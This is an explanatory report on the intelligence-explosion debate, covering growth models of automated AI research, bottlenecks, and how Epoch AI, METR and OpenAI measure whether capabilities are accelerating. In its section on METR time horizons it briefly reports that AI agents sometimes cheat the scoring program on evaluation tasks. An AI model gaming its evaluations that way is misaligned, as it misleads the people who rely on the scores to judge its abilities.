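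Chalmers argues that human-level AI is possible because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers reply that human thought isn't computation, or that a simulated mind wouldn't really understand anything. Chalmers avoids the second objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understands anything. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Sixteen years later, models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, though they still can't learn lasting lessons from their work as an average person does.

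Chalmers's argument for getting from human-level AI to something smarter requires a method of making AI that people can extend to produce greater intelligence. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the learning method and training for longer. Reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observed that better sex would not produce smarter babies. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't help either, since a perfect copy of a human brain is only as intelligent as the human. An opponent of this step has to hold that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit so recently.

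The step to superintelligence relies on what David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, under which any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%.

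Chalmers considered this thesis the most promising target for an opponent. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

His own defence of it was weak. He argued that Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, was only somewhat better at design than an average human, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this example comes from a single moment in the early days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns hold up over many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objected that the argument moves from intelligence to design skill, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse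 at designing computers.

Thorstad is right about Turing. But Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on intelligence. It requires only some ability, such as programming, where systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. AI research could be such an ability whether or not it correlates with general intelligence. This answers the objection about design skill but not the one about a single moment, which only evidence about the returns to AI research can answer.

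### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad expects those returns to fall mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. His most relevant example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but Nicholas Bloom and other economists found in 2020 that research productivity in the industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept up the pace by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than the people working on it, so replacing them with AI would not remove it.

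He uses the same finding against Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) also argued that AI could set off an explosion. In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement is the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of improvement takes. The effort put into improving computers was far from constant, but Bostrom supposed it was roughly constant while their capacity doubled every eighteen months. That implied improvement was getting easier as the machines got better, which is how he got hyperbolic growth.

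But ideas can get harder to find and growth can still accelerate, if the number of researchers rises fast enough to make up for it. A growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes this exact:

dA/dt = c·A^f·R^m

Here A is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given amount of computing power yields. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent m is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If m is 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent f describes how past progress affects further progress. When f is below 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, as in Thorstad's pond.

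Now let AI do the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop as a growing workforce, in which better AI adds to the supply of researchers and the larger supply produces still better AI. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, recent models assume that on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to A. To keep the same percentage growth rate, software that has doubled must also improve twice as fast in absolute terms. The doubling of A multiplies the speed by 2^f directly and by 2^m through the larger workforce. Growth therefore accelerates if f + m is above 1, which is the same as saying that

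r = m/(1 − f)

is above 1. In the long run, r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once.

If m = 0.6 and f = 0.5, a doubling of software speeds up progress by a factor of 1.41 × 1.52, or 2.14. That is slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep the doubling time constant, so r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before. If f is 0.3 instead, the factors are 1.23 and 1.52, which multiply to only 1.87. Then r is about 0.86, and each doubling takes 7% longer. Ideas get harder to find in both cases.

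If the first doubling takes six months, software becomes a thousand times better after 3.7 years when r is 1.2 and after 7 years when r is 0.86. By then a doubling takes three months on the faster path and a year on the slower one. The faster path reaches infinity after about seven and a half years, and the slower one never does. Yet the two paths reach their third doubling only two and a half months apart, so anyone watching from inside a laboratory could easily mistake one for the other. Automation would still matter if r were below 1. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones would immediately raise R, and progress would jump even if it slowed afterwards.

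### Estimates of r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. The same calculation can be applied to Thorstad's figures for chips. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes 21.5 doublings, while the eighteen-fold rise in research effort makes only 4.2. That puts r at about 5, far above the threshold for an explosion, even though chip research is Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find.

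Automating chip research still might not produce an explosion. New chips need new factories, and doubling the number of transistors may not double the number of useful AI researchers they can run. But falling research productivity is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion until someone compares it with how fast the research effort would grow.

For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, so efficiency triples. Staff numbers and the supply of chips for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is about 1. That is the threshold value, and the data are too poor to show whether the true value is above or below it. In other estimates they list, efficiency grows between 1.5-fold a year, for small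 models, and tenfold, for the whole process of developing a model. If research effort triples each year, that range puts r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

The figure for research effort is no more certain. Developers have mostly stopped disclosing how much computing power they use to train models, headcounts include people who do no research, and outsiders don't know how labs divide their budgets between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Effort may also have started growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster, dividing by an old growth rate gives too high a value for r.

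Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The loop judged most likely to keep accelerating, producing more chips, is also the slowest.

All this assumes that AI does the research. While humans still do much of it, the loop is weaker, because better AI raises research effort only to the extent that it helps the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From what engineers report, they estimate that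 the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. The 15% threshold assumes an r of 1. With an r of 2.1, the threshold would be about 7%, and the estimated 9% would already exceed it.

### More researchers or better ones

Ord points out that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the AI researchers in them become cheaper to run but no more capable. He treats the result as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

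*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that more researchers can't simply replace better ones. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper describes this as implausible. Its model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more researchers of the same kind, but only greater capability lets AI take on new tasks. Ord's lower bound is reasonable once AI can do every part of the research as well as an expert. Before then, even a million copies of a model may not make up for an ability it lacks, such as choosing promising experiments.

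Thorstad raises the related objection that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in the fifty years from 1972, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

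Ord's answer for chess is that the usual rating, Elo, is a logarithm, so each additional hundred points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is therefore improving exponentially when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent. Nobody has shown that one of these scales measures intelligence and the other doesn't. Chalmers recognized the same difficulty when he conceded that his argument would fail on some rescaled measures. Thorstad's figure of 33 million is a good objection to treating transistor counts as intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the r model, which depends only on how quickly AI can produce the next improvement in software.

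The choice of measure also affects what an infinity would mean. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. If the machine gets steadily more reliable, this time goes to infinity on the day its accuracy reaches 100%, even if nothing else happens that day.

AI's research ability might also explode without its other abilities improving as much, a possibility that Chalmers called a correlation obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues model it as a split between narrow abilities, which improve AI software, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI can practise designing algorithms without human help because a computer can check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but it can't so easily check whether a hospital is well run. AI might therefore improve rapidly at algorithm design, mathematics and programming while the economy grew much as before. Trammell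 and Korinek, reviewing economic models of advanced AI, likewise conclude that automating research might not transform growth by itself. In nearly all of those models, fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, raises growth dramatically.

### The slowest input sets the pace

Researchers also need things that better software doesn't supply. To find out whether a new training method works, a team usually has to train something with it, and that takes chips. Thorstad draws here on the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argued that the parts of a process that resist improvement limit the whole. Suppose AI does a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as humans, who still do the rest one step at a time. Then the whole project goes faster by a factor of

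1/(1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If an AI does half the work on a project instantly, the project only goes twice as fast. Charles Jones has since developed this idea as "weak links", after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Even if the model's r is well above 1 for the tasks that AI does, the laboratory as a whole can still slow down while it waits for the other tasks to be finished.

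But as the bottom rows of the table show, the limit rises tenfold when AI's share of the work goes from 90% to 99%, and it disappears at 100%. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. They model a network of industries in which research in one makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

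The dispute is then about the phrase "fast enough". The last few per cent of research tasks, such as judging which of a hundred plausible ideas deserves an expensive experiment, may be the hardest to automate. If so, AI could remain at 95% of tasks for years. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it doesn't estimate how long full automation would take to reach.

Even if AI did all the thinking, it would still need chips for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. If it can, a large team of brilliant researchers with few chips will study each result more closely and waste fewer runs. If it can't, the extra researchers will just wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this and got opposite answers from two models. In the first,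 computing power and labour replace each other easily, and an explosion could go ahead on existing chips. The second accounts for frontier experiments getting bigger as AI models do, and in it labour can hardly replace computing power.

Their data on wages and computing were limited, but better data might not settle the matter without knowing whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. If small models are enough, better software relieves the shortage of computing that it creates. But if methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers have to keep testing at nearly full scale, and the shortage remains.

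In an intermediate case, even a modest dependence on inputs other than labour can prevent an explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models research in general, gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7 and other inputs 0.3, because wages make up about 70% of research spending in the United States. If the other inputs stay fixed, a doubling of AI labour counts for only 0.7 of a doubling of research effort. An r of 1.2 then becomes 0.84, which means progress slows down. Labour's share is probably smaller in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would reduce r to 0.4. These calculations exaggerate the slowdown if better software makes experiments cheaper, or if AI takes over work that currently counts as equipment and other costs.

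The supply of chips has also been growing more than threefold a year, and labs with better models can raise the money to buy more. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the software loop to the hardware industry's rate of growth, not stop it.

AI will probably also be better at improving some parts of its own software than others, in which case progress would come in spurts. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI keeps reducing the amount one of them needs. Progress accelerates at first, but the total can't fall by more than half until AI starts improving the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues give another example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed. Better code can make it at most twice as fast. An early spurt would look just like the start of an explosion.

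### Limits on height and on speed

Thorstad also objects that physical growth always runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much power through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics limit intelligence but saw little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

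The two partly address different questions. A limit a million times above today's level rules out infinite improvement but still allows a thousandfold one. An explosion in software alone would also run on existing chips, so the size of transistors wouldn't limit it directly. Lower limits are a bigger obstacle to an explosion. Ord lists several that AI might reach long before any limit of physics, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do and the amount of training data available. Nobody knows where these limits are, so they cast more doubt on claims about godlike machines than on claims about machines well beyond the best human researchers.

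The time each round of improvement takes is a separate constraint. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined machines that take two years to double the speed of computers. Running at the new speed, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. But every round includes steps that take real time, such as training and testing the next model. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If a round always takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The r model allows infinity because it treats improvement as continuous, with no delay between a discovery and its use.

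Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. In one of Ord's examples, an AI measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Even if the monthly rate keeps rising this way forever, the measure is finite on every date. Rising growth rates alone therefore do not show that growth is hyperbolic, although many recent models treat the two as the same.

Generation times range from seconds to decades. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, a better method of initial training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades to develop. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. Ord thinks a plausible explosion would begin at the exponential pace of human research and speed up as AI shortened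 the generation times. It would then settle into a much faster exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. The growth rate would rise only while generation times were getting shorter. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, particularly for initial training and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

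## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster than before

The equations for an intelligence explosion use a single variable for how good AI is. Testing whether AI has begun to improve faster means measuring that variable, but intelligence has no natural unit. If a car doubles its speed in miles per hour, it also doubles its speed in kilometres per hour. With AI models, whether two improvements are the same size depends on the scale used, so the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to be speeding up.

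### Three models on five scales

The oldest measure is the percentage of a benchmark's problems that a model gets right. On a new and difficult test, models score near zero for a while, then climb, then level off just below 100%. Almost any benchmark will therefore show progress speeding up and then slowing down, even if the models improve steadily.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this ceiling by combining its many benchmarks through item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams. In a common version, the chance that a model gets a question right is

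1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and s is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results at once, and harder benchmarks extend the scale upwards. The size of a point is arbitrary, though. Epoch AI fixed it by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

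METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon is at least measured in minutes, a familiar unit, and one can count how many times it has doubled.

The table applies these measures to three models released about nine months apart. The index scores are from Epoch AI and the time horizons are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The two tests are hypothetical. Every question has a difficulty of 140 index points on the easy test and 160 on the hard one, and five extra points of ability multiply a model's odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

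| Measure | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, minutes | 5 | 60 | 320 | 55 | 260 |
| Doublings of time horizon | 0 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| ECI | 128.8 | 141.8 | 150.0 | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Easy test, % | 10 | 59 | 88 | 49 | 29 |
| Hard test, % | 0.2 | 2.6 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |

Progress sped up when measured in minutes and on the hard test, and slowed down on the other three measures. The margins of error are wide (METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve), so the table is a poor guide to what happened in 2025. More precise figures still wouldn't make the measures agree, because they use different scales.

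The shape of a trend also depends on the scale. If the number of doublings rises linearly, the horizon in minutes grows exponentially. If the number of doublings grows exponentially, the horizon in minutes grows faster than any exponential. Similarly, squaring every ECI score would keep the models in the same order but make a straight trend bend upwards.

Sudden changes of pace are harder to hide or create by rescaling the scores than gradual ones. Suppose a score climbs by 6 points a year until some date and by 14 a year after it. Squaring the scores turns both stretches into curves, but the slope still jumps by a factor of 14/6 at that date. Only a scale with a kink at the same point could remove the jump, and only a scale with a kink could create one where there was none. A smooth rescaling can, however, add or remove gradual acceleration, which is the only difference in shape between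 a straight line and an exponential or a hyperbola.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures. The first was the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The others were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must write code to solve.

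To each measure the researchers fitted eight curves, in order of how fast they eventually grow. The slowest was a single straight line, meaning a constant pace. Next came a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and then a line with at most one bend. The other five all curve upwards: a line with a slight logarithmic lift, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and finally a hyperbola,

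y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

which goes to infinity on the date t₀. Epoch AI describes this one as a "singularity" model.

A flexible curve can always be made to fit past scores, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted scores that weren't used to fit it. For the ECI, they fitted all eight curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the later scores. They repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the end of the record. They decided in advance that the main test would be predicting scores six months ahead. They also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve predicted best, and counted any curve that came first in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. Because a burst of product releases can look like faster progress, they repeated the whole analysis with the data arranged in four different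 ways, and the main conclusions didn't change.

On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, progress had clearly sped up, and the pair of unconnected lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, started higher than the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI is cautious about the cause of the speed-up because labs also began to use more computing power on each answer in the same few months.

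WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. The scores also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a modest change.

The test did not single out the hyperbola or rule it out. Several of the upward curves did well on individual measures, and they hardly differ over a few months. Suppose an index starts out rising by 10 points a year on a hyperbola that reaches infinity after ten years. It gains 25 points in the first two years. A quadratic with the same starting slope and the same height at two years stays within a fifth of a point of the hyperbola over that period, and is only half a point behind six months later. Epoch AI's 90% range for a single frontier model's score is about six points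 wide. The two curves are nearly 20 points apart by year five, and in year ten the hyperbola is infinite while the quadratic has gained 225 points, but a four-year record with a six-month test is too short to show that difference.

The three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Checkable problems are easy to turn into benchmarks, and reinforcement learning also requires them. Labs may therefore have sped up the abilities that researchers find easiest to measure. If so, the agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it seems, because all three would accelerate even if AI's ability to run a meeting or judge a manuscript improved at the old pace. WeirdML is some evidence for this, though it also tests programming.

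In a later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to the start of September 2026, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on the ECI and the best reasoning models gained 14. The trend line for reasoning models began almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 it was 18 points above where the old line would have been. So the initial jump accounts for roughly a quarter of the lead, and the steeper slope for the rest.

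The date of the change is less certain than its size. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, and that time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The six-month gap between the two dates isn't surprising, because few models set records and their scores are noisy.

Since September 2024 the ECI trend has been straight. No model beat Claude Fable 5's June 2026 score by the middle of August, which left the best score about two points below the line. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a later record of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The line gives between 165 and 168 for September to early November. This is what one would expect after a single step up in pace. A hyperbola would need the pace to keep rising, and on this scale there is no sign that it has.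 (The index is an average, and Lee finds that it hides differences. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.)

The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast, but the frontier as a whole never sped up a second time. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. The more popular explanation for Anthropic's change is that AI agents had started to help with the research, but nobody proposed that for OpenAI in 2024, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

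### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon has had more influence on public debate than any index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries every task six times. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program and correct those results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, p, on tasks that take a human t minutes:

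log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when log₂ t equals α/β, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary widely. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The human times are for people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knows the code would often be much quicker.

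METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted those years much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026 METR added tasks, raising the total from 170 to 228, and measured again. The doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 in a year.

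Part of this apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set and 131 days with the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks are better but accepts that they measure something slightly different.

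The human times also contain errors, but these matter less for this purpose. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks whose times were only estimates. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it. For instance, if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and recent growth would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

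Equal multiples of time may not be equal gains in capability. The newsletter Understanding AI calculated that GPT-5 could do tasks "5,400 times" harder than GPT-2 could, since GPT-5 managed about three hours of human work and GPT-2 about two seconds. That is correct if difficulty is proportional to time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), tested a weaker assumption built into METR's curve: that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship between time and difficulty from 228 tasks and 26 models, without fixing its shape in advance. Difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although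 both are tenfold increases.

Frontier models crossed the flat stretch of this scale between May 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour. Their horizons would have grown quickly in those months even if their ability had improved at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their result can't explain why the ECI accelerated too. But it does weaken the time horizon as separate evidence for a speed-up in 2024, and it suggests that the 89-day doubling time overstates how fast ability improved.

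By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. Only 31 of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the other 26. METR looks for the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half. When a model solves nearly every task, that length is beyond the longest tasks in the set, so METR has to extrapolate. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That range runs from no better than the model's predecessor to more than three doublings ahead of it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

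METR published its next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and METR now also computes its own capability index. Longer tasks would help with measurement, but they are expensive. If METR timed several professionals on a month-long task, it would have to pay for several months of skilled work and would get one data point. If horizons double every three or four months, a new set of tasks could be out of date soon after it is finished.

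### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

AI capabilities can also be measured without tasks, by how well a model predicts text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published such figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In his view, the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a model to predict a huge body of data. This is equivalent to compressing the data, because predictable text takes less space to store. He proposed that labs compare their models by this measure and use the results in shared safety standards.

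The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with a sentence about liking chocolate. The model receives every word before "chocolate" and assigns a probability to that word coming next. The loss is the average, over all the words in the test, of the natural logarithm of this probability with the minus sign dropped. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39, one that gives each a half has 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have zero. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained on text but not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

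OpenAI tested 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same private sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On the fitted lines, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year afterwards. Loss fell further in the nine months to mid-November than in all the years from GPT-3.5 to February 2026. How much faster loss fell depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

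This break is sharp, so a change of scale would not easily remove it, but it might still be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the question of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. OpenAI changed how it divides text with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would look smaller than it was, making the earlier line too flat and the break too sharp. The test sample is also small, and Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole graph was an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

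He also notices that loss barely changed before the break. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from what happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects to relying on loss because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

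In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) thinks ordinary human research, with no help from AI, could explain a stall followed by a burst, and that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI tried for about two years to scale up pretraining and failed. It then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving together. Researchers had kept finding better methods during the stall, and the company had kept acquiring chips, so it had a lot of accumulated progress to release. The five or six months between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for another large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. Gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened.

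Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December, and according to Techkoll, METR thinks it too has fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that hadn't stalled would have no backlog, and so a smaller burst. Still, Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened, which a problem peculiar to OpenAI can't explain. The two companies use different test data, so nobody can directly compare the size of the changes.

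It is still unclear why loss broke so sharply from its trend in February 2026 while the ECI kept rising in a straight line. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. From 2024, OpenAI's models got better at this while their base models did not improve. In 2026 the base models improved instead. The ECI could therefore have risen at much the same rate throughout. METR offers this as a possible explanation and has reviewed the note less than its usual research. If it is right, the burst in pretraining mainly sustained the pace of 2025 rather than adding to it.

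### A jump or a faster pace

A one-off jump in AI capabilities and a lasting rise in pace look the same at first. If the ECI frontier's speed doubled tomorrow, from 14 points a year to 28, the frontier would be 7 points above the current trend line after six months, the same place a single jump of 7 points would have put it. That would be barely enough to notice, since Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting model extends about 6 points above the line at the end of 2026. It would take about another six months to tell which kind of change had occurred. By then, the faster pace would have put the frontier 14 points above the line, while a single jump would have left it 7 points above.

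The data can also support a combination of a jump and a faster trend. METR argued that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, and ruled out a jump as the only explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that it fit quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

The ECI has risen more steeply for about two years, long enough to count the acceleration of 2024 as a real change of pace. But the faster pace could still depend on something temporary, such as rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning. Labs spent little on it at first, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total budgets. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the budget does, and the gains from it should slow unless the methods improve. The burst of improvement in base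 models in 2026 may have hidden such a slowdown.

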